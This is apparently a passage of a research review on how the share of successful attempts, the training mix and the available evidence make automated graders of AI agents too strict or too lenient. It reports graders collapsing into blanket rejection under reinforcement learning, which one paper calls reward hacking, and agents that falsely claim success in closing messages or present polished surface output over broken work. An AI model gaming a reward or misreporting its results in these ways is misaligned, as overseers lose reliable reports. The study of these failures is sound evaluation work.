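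Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, found that rarity can also make people more lenient. They showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, in colours ranging from purple to blue. The students judged whether each dot was blue, without feedback. At first, half of the dots came from the bluer half of the range. This share stayed at 50% for one group and fell in steps to 6% for the other.

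As blue dots became rare, students in the second group began to call some dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students in the group with a stable mix did not change. The effect persisted despite a warning that blue dots would become less common, an instruction to be consistent and a $10 bonus offered to the most consistent participants. When blue dots became more common in another experiment, the students' idea of blue narrowed.

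The researchers found the same pattern with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rare, people described more neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to grading, 84 students were asked to approve or reject 240 short research proposals. Some proposals were ambiguous, such as one to give participants a plant described as a remedy for itching that would actually cause it. For one group, the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. Those students then rejected more of the ambiguous proposals than they had at the start.

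### How feedback reverses the effect

The results conflict less than they seem to, because many of the search experiments told people after each answer whether it was right. In *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021), 51 people judged coloured dots both with and without such feedback, and the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% in each condition. After the drop, people called fewer dots blue when they got feedback and more when they didn't.

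The proposed explanation is that people monitor different things with and without feedback. Without feedback, they can notice only that they keep answering "no", so they may suspect that they have become too strict and start to answer "yes" more often. With feedback, they can see their errors, which are mostly false alarms when there are few targets, so they naturally answer "yes" less often. For example, someone who is right on 80% of both targets and non-targets would make ten errors of each kind in 100 balanced cases, but would miss two targets and raise 18 false alarms if only ten of the 100 cases were targets.

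Later studies support the role of feedback but find less evidence that categories widen without it. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) asked experts and novices to identify cancerous blood cells, which made up 50% of the images at first and 20% later. Both groups became stricter with feedback, though the experts less so, and neither changed much without it. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found stricter judgments with feedback and only a weak, statistically unreliable shift toward leniency without it.

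People can become stricter without feedback if they know that targets are rare. In an earlier study described by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, Jennifer Trueblood and colleagues told experts and novices what share of the cells would be cancerous before each block of blood cell images. Both groups became stricter when the stated share was low. Telling a model grader in its prompt that the agent usually fails would give it the same reason to require more evidence.

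### What could happen to reference labels

Suppose people label 100 attempts by a weak agent, and only a few succeed. If the low-prevalence effect dominates, they will reject some borderline successes. If their concept of success widens instead, they will accept some attempts they would have rejected in a balanced set.

Which effect is more likely depends on how the labelling works. Annotators usually get no feedback, because their own labels serve as the truth. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security staff who check identity documents, makes the same point about screeners, who would not be needed if the right answer were already known. Without feedback, annotators could become more lenient, especially if the criterion is vague, such as whether a report is "professional". The shift should be smaller when success is clearly defined, such as whether a reservation exists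 in a database.

But annotators could become stricter if they know that the agent is weak, or if they have practised on attempts with the answers shown. In the skin-lesion study, people who had received feedback on a set with few targets remained stricter in the next set, so a practice batch made up mostly of failures could affect labels even after the feedback stops. Annotators who read long logs also face a search task, and could overlook the one line that shows that a rare attempt succeeded.

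These predictions come from judgments about dots, faces, cells and research proposals, so the size of the effect for agent attempts is uncertain. Caruso and colleagues found larger shifts when the difference in target frequency was larger, and most of the low-prevalence conditions they examined had targets in only 2 to 5% of cases. The effect would probably be smaller in a set where 20 or 30% of attempts succeed.

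Even a modest shift in the labels could look like a change in the grader. Suppose 10 of the 100 attempts are clear successes, 10 are borderline and 80 are clear failures. The grader passes all the clear successes, half of the borderline attempts and none of the clear failures. If lenient annotators label every borderline attempt a success, the grader looks too strict, with 75% recall and 100% specificity. If strict annotators label them all failures, the same verdicts give 100% recall and 94% specificity, so the grader looks slightly too lenient.

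## Experiments on the mix of cases a grader is trained on

The cases a grader is trained on, unlike examples in a prompt, can affect its verdicts even when it later judges one attempt at a time. Developers train graders in two main ways. In supervised training, they adjust the model to predict the labels of example attempts. In reinforcement learning, the model writes verdicts and is rewarded for correct ones. A shortage of successes should affect the two methods differently.

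### What a reward for correct verdicts pays for

Suppose a grader earns one point for a correct verdict and nothing for a wrong one. Its average reward is its accuracy on the training set, so a grader that marks every attempt as a failure averages 0.75 when 75% of the attempts are failures.

| Grader | Average reward with 75% failures | Average reward with 50% failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0.75 | 0.50 |
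| Passes half of all attempts at random | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% recall, 70% specificity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 60% recall, 90% specificity | 0.825 | 0.75 |

When 75% of the cases are failures, a grader scores higher by rejecting everything than by recognising 70% of successes and 70% of failures. To score higher than it would by rejecting everything, its recall must be more than three times its false-accept rate, whereas in a balanced set it only has to do better than chance.

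A good enough grader therefore would not increase its reward by collapsing, even on the skewed set. But reinforcement learning changes the grader in small steps, and the grader may be poor at the start. In *CoVerRL*, Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026) analysed how strongly each attempt pushes the grader under a common training algorithm, GRPO. Successes push it towards "yes" and failures towards "no", with a strength proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the grader's current probability of answering "yes" for that attempt.

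A grader that cannot yet tell successes from failures has the same p for both, so the effect of each failure on training cancels out that of one success. If the two are equally common, training does not push the grader towards either answer overall, and it improves only by learning to distinguish them. With three failures for every success, half of the attempts are failures with no successes to cancel them, and these push the grader towards "no". It can then increase its reward fastest by saying "no" more often, whatever the attempt looks like.

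### Two graders that collapsed into rejection

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saw this happen while training graders for solutions to mathematics problems. In their method, Mirror-Critique, a small language model compares attempted solutions with correct ones and writes step-by-step critiques, each ending in True or False. The researchers used only the critiques with the right verdict for supervised training. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on whether the grader's True or False matched the label.

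When about 75% of the training cases were failures, the grader quickly moved towards answering False to everything. Sampling successes and failures in equal numbers solved this problem, and the larger grader's reward and F1 both rose gradually during training.

Yang and colleagues call the collapse reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the developers did not intend. But the grader could earn high reward on such a set without a loophole, by rejecting every case.

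This is fairly direct evidence that a shortage of successes can change a grader's verdicts, since the mix changed while the task and the type of reward stayed the same. However, the paper does not report the grader's recall or specificity before and after balancing, and it tests no ratio between 1:3 and 1:1. The researchers also restricted the final training set to harder questions, which may have contributed to the difference.

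The training method could also make such a collapse hard to reverse. For each solution, the grader wrote 16 critiques, and the algorithm reinforced those whose reward was above the group's average. If the grader answers False in all 16 critiques of a correct solution, they all get zero reward, so none is above average and the grader learns nothing from its mistake. A grader with a 20% chance of answering True would do so at least once in 97% of such groups, but one with a 1% chance would do so in only 15%.

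Pan and colleagues report a more complete collapse, but with a less controlled comparison. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to check the solutions. They had no reference answers, so they treated the most common answer to each problem as correct. Their baseline combined this voting with an existing method for training a model to check and revise its own work. The baseline's recall fell to nearly zero and its specificity rose to nearly 100%. Because the model revised any solution it judged wrong, its final accuracy also fell, from around 45% to almost zero.

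CoVerRL, which did not collapse, trains the grader on equal numbers of solutions with the majority answer and solutions with a rare answer. It also uses a different training algorithm from the baseline and discards problems on which the grader rejects the majority answer. Any of these changes could have prevented the collapse. Pan and colleagues think the collapse happened partly because solutions that reach the majority answer tend to resemble one another, while wrong ones differ widely, so the grader learned the features of wrong solutions and lost the ability to recognise right ones.

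### How supervised training shifts the scores

Supervised training does not reward constant rejection in the same way, because the usual training loss is lowest when a grader's score for an attempt equals the share of similar attempts that succeeded. For example, if 600 of 1,000 similar attempts in a balanced training set succeeded, the loss is lowest when the grader gives such attempts a score of 0.60.

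Now suppose the developer keeps every failure but only one success in eight. Of the 1,000 similar attempts, 75 successes and 400 failures remain, so the ideal score falls to 75 ÷ 475, or about 0.16, even though the attempts look the same as before.

The rule is easier to state with odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

learned odds = odds in a balanced set × (successes ÷ failures in the training set)

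A score of 0.60 corresponds to odds of 1.5. Dividing by eight gives 0.1875, which is again a score of about 0.16. The same calculation for three attempts at five ratios gives:

| Successes to failures in training | Weak attempt | Borderline attempt | Strong attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1:1 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 1:2 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 1:4 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.69 |
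| 1:8 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.53 |

With an acceptance threshold of 0.5, the borderline attempt passes at 1:1 and fails at 1:2. At 1:8, an attempt passes only if a grader trained on a balanced set would have scored it above 0.89. But the order of the three attempts is the same in every row, so the skew makes the grader stricter but no worse at telling better attempts from worse ones. A developer who knows the ratio can correct the scores or move the threshold.

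This is the ideal case, in which the grader has plenty of data and learns the right share for every kind of attempt. A real grader trained on few successes may also fail to learn what success looks like, and changing the threshold would not fix that.

### One grader trained at five ratios

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) tested these same five ratios in *SWE-RM*. Their grader reads the full record of a coding agent's attempt to fix a software problem, along with the agent's code changes, and answers YES or NO. Its score is the probability of YES relative to NO. They trained it by supervised learning on attempts labeled by software tests, and varied the mix while keeping the total number of attempts fixed.

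They then ran each version on attempts by two agents, Qwen3-Coder-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Max. Each agent had made 16,000 attempts, 32 at each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems.

Two of their measures separate the effects of the skew. The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the chance that the grader scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ranking, and it does not change if all the scores drop by the same amount.

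Expected calibration error measures how closely a grader's scores match actual success rates. The researchers divided the attempts into ten groups by score and compared each group's average score with the share of its attempts that had succeeded. For example, if a group's average score is 0.9 but only 60% of its attempts succeeded, the gap is 0.3. The calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of attempts in each group.

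The mix had little effect on ranking:

| Successes to failures in training | AUC on Flash | AUC on Max | Flash tasks solved with selection | Max tasks solved with selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.755 | 62.0% | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.734 | 60.8% | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.736 | 61.0% | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.742 | 61.6% | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.738 | 60.2% | 70.6% |

The last two columns show how many tasks the agent solves when the grader picks the highest-scoring of 32 attempts. Without selection, Flash solves 51.6% and Max 67.0%. Even the grader trained at 1:8 raises these rates by 8.6 and 3.6 points. The best and worst ratios differ by only nine tasks out of 500 for Flash and twelve for Max.

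Calibration error changed much more, rising from 0.080 at 2:1 to 0.349 at 1:8 on Flash's attempts and from 0.121 to 0.541 on Max's. The 0.541 must come largely from scores that are too low, because if Max succeeded on about 67% of these attempts, a grader that gave every attempt a perfect score would have an error of only 0.33.

### How much the test attempts explain

Whether a score is too low depends on how often the test attempts succeed. Both agents succeeded on more than half of their attempts, so a grader trained mostly on failures was bound to underrate them. On a harder benchmark, where one attempt in nine succeeded, the 1:8 grader might have been the best calibrated of the five.

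A simple baseline for judging how much of the error comes from this mismatch is a grader that has learned only the base rate of its training set and gives every attempt that score. At 1:8, it would score every attempt 0.11. Its calibration error would be the difference between 0.11 and the test attempts' success rate, which is about 0.41 for Flash and 0.56 for Max. The next table compares this baseline with the measured error at each ratio, assuming the agents succeeded at their usual rates.

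| Successes to failures in training | Flash: measured error | Flash: baseline | Max: measured error | Max: baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.080 | 0.151 | 0.121 | 0.003 |
| 1:1 | 0.132 | 0.016 | 0.157 | 0.170 |
| 1:2 | 0.235 | 0.183 | 0.371 | 0.337 |
| 1:4 | 0.185 | 0.316 | 0.299 | 0.470 |
| 1:8 | 0.349 | 0.405 | 0.541 | 0.559 |

The mismatch explains the large errors at 1:8 well. A real grader should do slightly better than the baseline at that ratio, because it gives successes higher scores and the test attempts contain more of them. The measured errors are slightly lower than the baseline's. The mismatch also explains why the errors from 1:1 to 1:8 are larger on Max, the more successful agent.

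It cannot explain why the error on both agents is smaller at 1:4 than at 1:2, even though the skew is greater at 1:4. Since the same two graders produced the results for both agents, something about those graders is probably responsible, such as which attempts were in their training sets. Shum and colleagues report one result for each ratio, so it is hard to tell how much the errors would vary if they repeated the training.

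Matching also explains only part of the advantage of 2:1 over 1:1. Max succeeds about twice as often as it fails, so 2:1 matches its attempts almost exactly. Flash's attempts are close to balanced, which should favour 1:1, but 2:1 had the lower error there too. The 2:1 mix also had the highest AUC on both agents. One possible reason is that successes were scarce. With a fixed total, moving from 1:1 to 2:1 raises the number of successes by a third, and the added successes may have been more informative than the failures they replaced.

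Mislabelled failures could be another reason. Software tests that are too specific sometimes reject correct work. The researchers had already removed tasks with no successful attempts, suspecting unfair tests or vague instructions. If some mislabelled failures remained, a training set with fewer failures would contain fewer of them.

Shum and colleagues trained their final grader on two successes for every failure, and had too few successes to try a higher ratio. Their results support this mix over a balanced one for these two agents, but a grader trained on it would probably overrate an agent that usually fails.

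### Good ranking with misleading scores

A grader that gives low scores but ranks attempts well is still useful for picking the best of several attempts, but it is poor at judging whether a single attempt succeeded, at least with a threshold of 0.5. Shum and colleagues do not report how many attempts each version would have passed at that threshold, so the experiment shows that scores shifted but not how the shift affected recall.

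The researchers found that graders that perform similarly at selection can differ greatly in other uses. In selection, two of their early graders raised the share of tasks solved by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. When the researchers used them as rewards to train a coding agent, one produced steady improvement, while training with the other became unstable and eventually collapsed. The grader that produced steady improvement was about three times as well calibrated, and its AUC was 0.095 higher.

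The better grader was trained on two successes for every failure, and the worse one on one success for every four failures. The worse grader was also trained on attempts by a different model, all from a single collection of tasks. The ratio experiment suggests that the shortage of successes alone would have lowered AUC by much less than the gap between the two graders.

The amount of training data can matter as much as the mix. A version of the grader trained on 500 attempts had a calibration error of 0.481, seven times that of a version trained on 100,000. So when a grader trained on few cases is poorly calibrated, imbalance may not be the cause.

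### Skew towards a favourable verdict

If graders learn the base rate of verdicts in their training data, training them on mostly favourable verdicts should make them lenient. Hu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model*, observed something like this with Themis, a grader that rates chatbot responses from 1 to 5. They trained it on evaluations written by GPT-4. About 56% of the single-response evaluations had a score of 4, and an early version of Themis gave far too many 4s.

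The researchers removed some of these evaluations to distribute the scores more evenly, then retrained the grader, Themis. Its average distance from human scores fell from 1.068 points to 0.908. GPT-4, Themis's teacher, had an error of 0.868, so rebalancing closed about four-fifths of the gap between the two, even though it left less training data.

A second measure improved much less, from 0.455 to 0.467, compared with 0.509 for GPT-4. It gives full credit for matching the human score and a quarter of the credit for being one point away, so rebalancing seems to have reduced large errors more than it increased exact matches. The mix of scores in the test set probably matters as well. On a later version of the benchmark, human scores averaged about 2.9, so a grader biased toward 4s would often score too high.

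Hu and colleagues report these numbers in a short account of practical lessons, with less detail than a controlled experiment would need. Even so, the result supports the broader claim that graders drift towards whichever verdict is common in training. If that claim is right, graders drift towards "fail" because that verdict is common in their training data, rather than because of anything peculiar to failures.

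### Balancing as a precaution

Many developers balance their training data without measuring the effect. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a grader on 1,318 successful attempts by coding agents and the same number of randomly drawn failures. An agent that solved 20.6% of tasks on its own solved 32.0% when the grader chose among 16 attempts, but this does not show that balancing the data caused the improvement. The researchers also tried other mixes of successes and failures, though their conclusions from these trials are about which agents the attempts should come from. They recommend combining attempts by the agent being graded with attempts by other models.

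For a grader of a different type of agent, they also included at most two successes from each task. Easy tasks produce more successes than hard ones, so a set with equal numbers of successes and failures can still have most of its successes on easy tasks and most of its failures on hard ones. A grader could score well on such a set by judging how hard the task looks, without checking whether the agent completed it.

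Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dockerless*, allowed up to four failures for each success when they trained a grader that inspects code without running it. They say this limit follows the recipe of Shum and colleagues, but that recipe settled on two successes for each failure. They report no comparison with other limits.

A set at that limit would lower a score of 0.60 to about 0.27, but their results would not show the shift because they measured AUC on a balanced test set, and AUC depends only on ranking. They also used the grader mainly in ways that need only good ranking. They used it to select the top 4,000 of 16,000 attempts as training data for an agent, and in reinforcement learning its scores mattered only relative to those of other attempts at the same task. The same grader might be much too strict if used to pass every attempt that scores above 0.5.

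### When training has to teach rejection

All of these effects depend on how the grader behaves before training. In *SWE-CRITIX*, Hu and Chong (2026) started with Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open reasoning model. It accepted almost everything when asked to judge 43,445 attempts by a coding agent, about 66% of which had succeeded. They then trained it with supervised learning, followed by reinforcement learning, and tested it again after each stage.

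| | Before training | After supervised training | After reinforcement learning | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes accepted (of 28,741) | 24,536 (85%) | 19,340 (67%) | 24,499 (85%) | 28,741 (100%) |
| Failures rejected (of 14,704) | 51 (0.3%) | 9,181 (62%) | 9,426 (64%) | 0 (0%) |
| Accuracy | 57% | 66% | 78% | 66% |
| Balanced accuracy | 43% | 65% | 75% | 50% |

The untrained model was even more lenient than its 85% recall suggests. It missed successes almost entirely because it failed to give a usable answer. The published counts include 37,159 verdicts from it, and all but 68 of them were passes. (They imply that about 14% of the attempts received no usable verdict, though the paper puts the share of badly formatted answers at 9.6%.)

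Both training stages used equal numbers of successes and failures. For supervised training, the researchers chose one successful and one failed attempt at each of many tasks, so the grader could not tell them apart by task difficulty. This stage taught the grader to reject attempts, but it then rejected slightly too many. It passed 57% of attempts, fewer than had succeeded, and was no more accurate than a grader that accepted everything. Reinforcement learning then restored its recall without lowering its specificity.

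Accuracy still overstates how well the final grader performs on part of the test set. On R2E-Gym, one of the three collections of tasks, the grader scored 62%, while accepting every attempt would have scored 68%.

The supervised stage was probably necessary. In the reinforcement learning stage, the grader wrote a group of eight verdicts on each attempt and could learn from a group only if its verdicts differed. The untrained model rejected so few failures that at most about 3% of the groups would have contained a correct rejection. Hu and Chong leave open whether reinforcement learning could work on its own.

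In one of Pan and colleagues' experiments, the CoVerRL grader also started out lenient. Early in training, it caught only about 22% of wrong solutions. This rose to nearly 50%, while the grader continued to accept about 95% of correct ones. Their formula suggests that balanced training would have this effect because, at the starting rates, the grader is less certain about wrong solutions, so each one changes it almost twice as much as a correct one does.

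A training set of mostly failures might have corrected either model's leniency faster, but with a greater risk of making the model too strict. SWE-CRITIX tested only the balanced mix, so its published results can't show whether this is true. Hu and Chong plan to try ratios of 2:1, 1:2 and 4:1 next.

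## Which way graders err on agent benchmarks

On one of the hardest agent benchmarks, where agents usually fail, an automated grader reported more than twice as many successes as people did. If a shortage of successes made graders lean towards "fail", this grader would have reported too few.

### A threshold tuned on mostly failures

The Remote Labor Index contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with a professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) report in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent completed only 2.5% of the projects when the benchmark came out. They used human evaluators because grading the work requires specialised software that they thought automated graders couldn't operate. The evaluators agreed with one another more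 than 94% of the time. This is weak evidence that they accept the same projects, because two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time.

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, published in July 2026, describes an attempt to automate the grading. The grader was an agent that opened both sets of files in real applications and inspected them as a client would. Its developers tuned one acceptance threshold on four earlier agents, so that the grader passed about as many projects as people had. They then ran it on two newer agents:

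| Agent | Accepted by people | Accepted by the grader | Grader's false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four earlier agents, used for tuning | 3.3% | about 3% | at most 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% (15 of 240) | 17.9% (43 of 240) | at least 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% (20 of 240) | 18.8% (45 of 240) | at least 11% |

The last column follows from the other two. The grader passed 43 of GPT-5.5's projects, but people accepted only 15. Even if the 43 included all 15, the other 28 passes were mistakes, so the grader passed at least 28 of the 225 failures. The same reasoning gives at least 25 of 220 for Opus 4.8. On the earlier agents, the false-accept rate would be only about 3% even if every pass was a mistake.

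The false-accept rate therefore more than tripled, which a change in base rate alone cannot explain. If a grader has fixed error rates and reports the correct success rate when that rate is 3.3%, it understates higher success rates. Such a grader could have reported at most 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and only if it made no mistakes.

Most of the grader's passes for the newer agents were wrong, so rejecting every project would have been more accurate. The grader still ranked the agents much as humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

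The newer agents' failures may have looked better. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was untextured and malformed. A grader has to open the 3D file to notice this, and the Center for AI Safety believes current graders are not good enough at using 3D software. The threshold probably suited the failures of weaker agents, which were easier to spot. Tuning on a set that was 97% failures did not make the grader too strict for the next agents.

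### Different graders on the same attempts

When graders judge the same attempts, the base rate can't explain differences between them. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark that allows this comparison. Annotators wrote pairs of similar instructions for computer tasks and recorded themselves carrying out each one. Each recording counts as a success when paired with its own instruction and as a failure when paired with the other. In one failure, the instruction was to make a logo with a triangle, but the annotator drew a pentagon, then recoloured and exported it as requested.

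The harder part of the benchmark has 227 successes and 301 failures, a base rate of 43% success. Some graders received the whole record in a single request. Others ran in a harness, a program that lets a model open files and screenshots as it needs them.

| Grader | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, Codex harness | 71.8% | 90.0% | 80.9% |
| GPT-5.5, single request | 56.4% | 80.7% | 68.6% |
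| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code harness | 76.7% | 75.4% | 76.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, single request | 93.8% | 61.5% | 77.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B, OpenCode harness | 75.3% | 65.4% | 70.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, Gemini CLI harness | 58.6% | 45.5% | 52.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, OpenHands harness | 25.1% | 67.1% | 46.1% |

GPT-5.5 in Codex graded strictly, and Qwen in a single request graded leniently. Assuming all their answers were usable, their grades imply success rates of about 37% and 62%, respectively, for the same attempts. Changing only the harness lowered Flash Lite's recall from 59% to 25%. Some of that drop may come from missing and malformed answers, which Lù and colleagues counted as errors, rather than from strictness.

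The easier part of the benchmark has a lower base rate, 34%, but most graders did much better on it, and GPT-5.5 in Codex reached a balanced accuracy of 92.6%. All the failures in both parts are near misses, in which someone competently completed a slightly different task. Real agents also crash, loop or stop early, and graders probably reject those failures more easily.

Changing the model inside a grader can also change how strict the grader is. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, tested two existing graders of web agents, WebVoyager and WebJudge, with their original models and with GPT-5.2. They kept the prompts the same and used the same 140 attempts, about 58% of which had succeeded. Switching WebVoyager from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered its recall from 76% to 56% and raised its specificity from 55% to 90%.

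Rosset and colleagues also developed a grader, the Universal Verifier. It writes a checklist from the task description, finds the screenshots most relevant to each item, and looks for harmful side effects. Their older checklists included requirements that nobody had asked for. In one task, a user wanted a concert listing and some songs by the performers, but the checklist also required ticket information and links, so the old grader failed an agent that had done what the user wanted. Bhonsle and colleagues' checklists had a similar flaw.

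The finished Universal Verifier was still strict, with 68% recall and 99% specificity on the 140 attempts. A shortage of successes cannot account for this, because its developers had revised it on the same set, where most attempts were successes. They were especially concerned about mistaken passes, and when they had an AI agent continue the revisions, they automatically undid any change that raised the false-accept rate.

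### What the grader can see

Graders also become stricter or more lenient depending on the evidence they get. Lù and colleagues gave Qwen 3.6 27B different parts of the record for 524 attempts. It accepted 82% of successes and rejected 34% of failures when it had the instruction and the log of actions. When the final screenshot replaced the log, it accepted 41% of successes and rejected 57% of failures.

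More evidence can raise a grader's recall without making it accept more failures. In *VeriCUA*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) built a grader that inspects the phone or computer after the agent has finished. They tested it on 33 successful and 41 failed attempts at AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The grader accepted 19 of the successes when it could only look at the screen, and 29 when it could also read files and databases. It accepted three failures in each case.

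This grader can abstain when it finds too little evidence, and Sun and colleagues count an abstention as a fail. Their figures for accuracy with and without abstentions show how much this lowers recall:

| Benchmark | Successes missed | Missed through abstention | Wrongly judged to be failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld (phone tasks) | 4 of 33 | 4 | 0 |
| OSWorld (desktop tasks) | 46 of 160 | 42 | 4 |
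| ScienceBoard (scientific software) | 16 of 40 | 13 | 3 |

The grader rarely concluded that a successful attempt had failed. Its low recall on ScienceBoard, where only 24% of attempts succeeded, comes mostly from missing proof and the rule for handling such cases.

Other evidence leads graders to pass failed attempts. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports that graders treat an agent's confident closing message as a sign of completion. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in personal apps, 76% of failures by agents that explicitly signal completion included a false claim of success. A set made up mostly of failures can therefore contain many attempts that look successful to a grader that relies on the agent's account.

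### When most of the work is acceptable

Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, found that graders were very lenient on a set of mostly acceptable work. They had 14 models grade model-written feedback on 366 incorrect Python programs by school students. People judged about 92.5% of the feedback valid. Most of the graders accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

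A grader with those rates would be right about 91% of the time, slightly less often than one that accepted everything, just as a grader that rejects everything has an advantage on a set of mostly failures. However, each request covered only one student's program and the feedback on it, so the graders had no information about how common valid feedback was. Their prompt did include a worked example, and the only verdict in its published version is "valid", which may have made them more likely to accept, as mostly positive examples did in the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues.

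The choice of model mattered here too. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other grader, but also had the lowest recall, 83.8%. Voting among the models helped only a little. A majority vote rejected 19% of the invalid feedback, and lowering the threshold to four rejections out of 14 raised this to 31%. The 14 models unanimously accepted more than a quarter of the invalid feedback.

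Jain and colleagues then corrected the graders' totals instead of their individual verdicts. The formula for the reported success rate applies here too, with one acceptance rate for each of the 196 pairings of 14 graders with 14 feedback writers. They estimated all the unknown rates together, using human labels for some of the writers as an anchor. Without human labels, the largest error in a writer's estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points. With labels for five writers, the error for a sixth writer averaged 1.2 points.

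This correction assumes that a grader's recall and specificity are the same for every writer. The assumption worked for these writers, but it would have failed on the Remote Labor Index, where the false-accept rate differed sharply between agents.

On a second set of mostly acceptable work, a grader made the opposite error. In *PROBE* (2026), a grader checked whether agents had complied with policies. People found violations in 42 of 207 cases, while the grader reported violations in 159. If compliance counts as success, the base rate of success was 80%, but the grader accepted only 27% of the successes and rejected 90% of the failures.

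Studies of graders for reinforcement learning more often find that graders are too lenient. According to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026), one model grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a mathematics benchmark and rejected 16.2% of right ones. An exception in the review, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones.

### The same graders at two base rates

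Three studies each ran the same graders on two sets with different base rates. Rosset and colleagues used their 140 attempts and 106 from another benchmark, Online-Mind2Web. Their published error rates imply base rates of about 58% and 16%. Sun and colleagues used OSWorld and ScienceBoard. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) used customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline.

| Grader | Base rates | Recall: more successes → fewer | Specificity: more successes → fewer |
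|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 58% → 16% | 76% → 88% | 55% → 40% |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 58% → 16% | 56% → 82% | 90% → 72% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 58% → 16% | 67% → 88% | 78% → 60% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 58% → 16% | 43% → 71% | 93% → 74% |
| Universal Verifier | 58% → 16% | 68% → 69% | 99% → 92% |
| Single-screenshot grader | 44% → 24% | 75% → 60% | 72% → 75% |
| Generated checking script | 44% → 24% | 78% → 73% | 74% → 78% |
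| VeriCUA | 44% → 24% | 71% → 60% | 86% → 95% |
| Customer-service grader | 40% → 29% | 83% → 59% | 61% → 61% |

All four versions of WebVoyager and WebJudge were more lenient on the set with fewer successes. The Universal Verifier's recall barely changed, but it also passed more failures on that set. The three graders in the middle of the table were stricter on ScienceBoard than on OSWorld, which fits the expected negative bias. The customer-service grader also had lower recall where successes were rarer, but the airline set contained only 17 successes.

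These differences do not show whether the base rate was the cause, because the tasks changed too. ScienceBoard uses specialised scientific software, and Sun and colleagues note that the generated scripts sometimes checked for results in the wrong place. Rosset and colleagues' two sets also came from different annotators.

*AgentRewardBench* shows that graders made different kinds of errors at the same base rate of success. People judged 356 of its 1,302 attempts successful, or 27%. At least 30% of each model grader's passes were wrong, while the original benchmarks' scripted checks tended to undercount successes.

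Graders can also guess the outcome of many attempts in this set from whether the agent exceeded its step limit. The agent exceeded this limit in 707 attempts, and only 6% of these succeeded, compared with 52% of the others. A grader that passed every attempt within the limit, without reading the task, would have 88% recall and 70% specificity. High scores on such a set may partly reflect this shortcut.

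### Successes recorded as failures

Some graders look lenient because the reference labels are too strict. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 attempts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two models labelled all of them, and two groups of people reviewed 104, including every case the models disagreed on.

They concluded that 16 of the attempts (10.7%) had actually succeeded and that another seven (4.7%) involved broken tasks. The scripted checks had wrongly rejected 5 of the 23 attempts from WebArena and 8 of the 57 from OSWorld, but none of the 24 from WorkArena. One WebArena check, for example, failed an agent that had correctly listed the books the user wanted. The checks were too strict because developers had often written them to recognise only one form of a correct answer.

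The 10.7% figure is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 7% to 17%, and the reviewers often disagreed on the harder cases. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so their audit cannot show how often the same benchmarks mark failed attempts as successes.

Labelling errors of this kind distort graders' measured scores most when recorded successes are rare. Suppose a benchmark records 50 successes and 950 failures, and 10.7% of those failures are really successes. The true number of successes is then about 152, three times the recorded number. A perfect grader would pass all 152, but its measured precision would be only 33%. Its measured accuracy would be 90%, while the always-no grader would score 95%.

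On OSWorld, this problem accounts for much of VeriCUA's apparent leniency. Under the official labels, it passed 28 of 201 failures, but Sun and colleagues found that about 18 of the 28 were real successes. Correcting those labels would lower its false-accept rate from 14% to about 5%.

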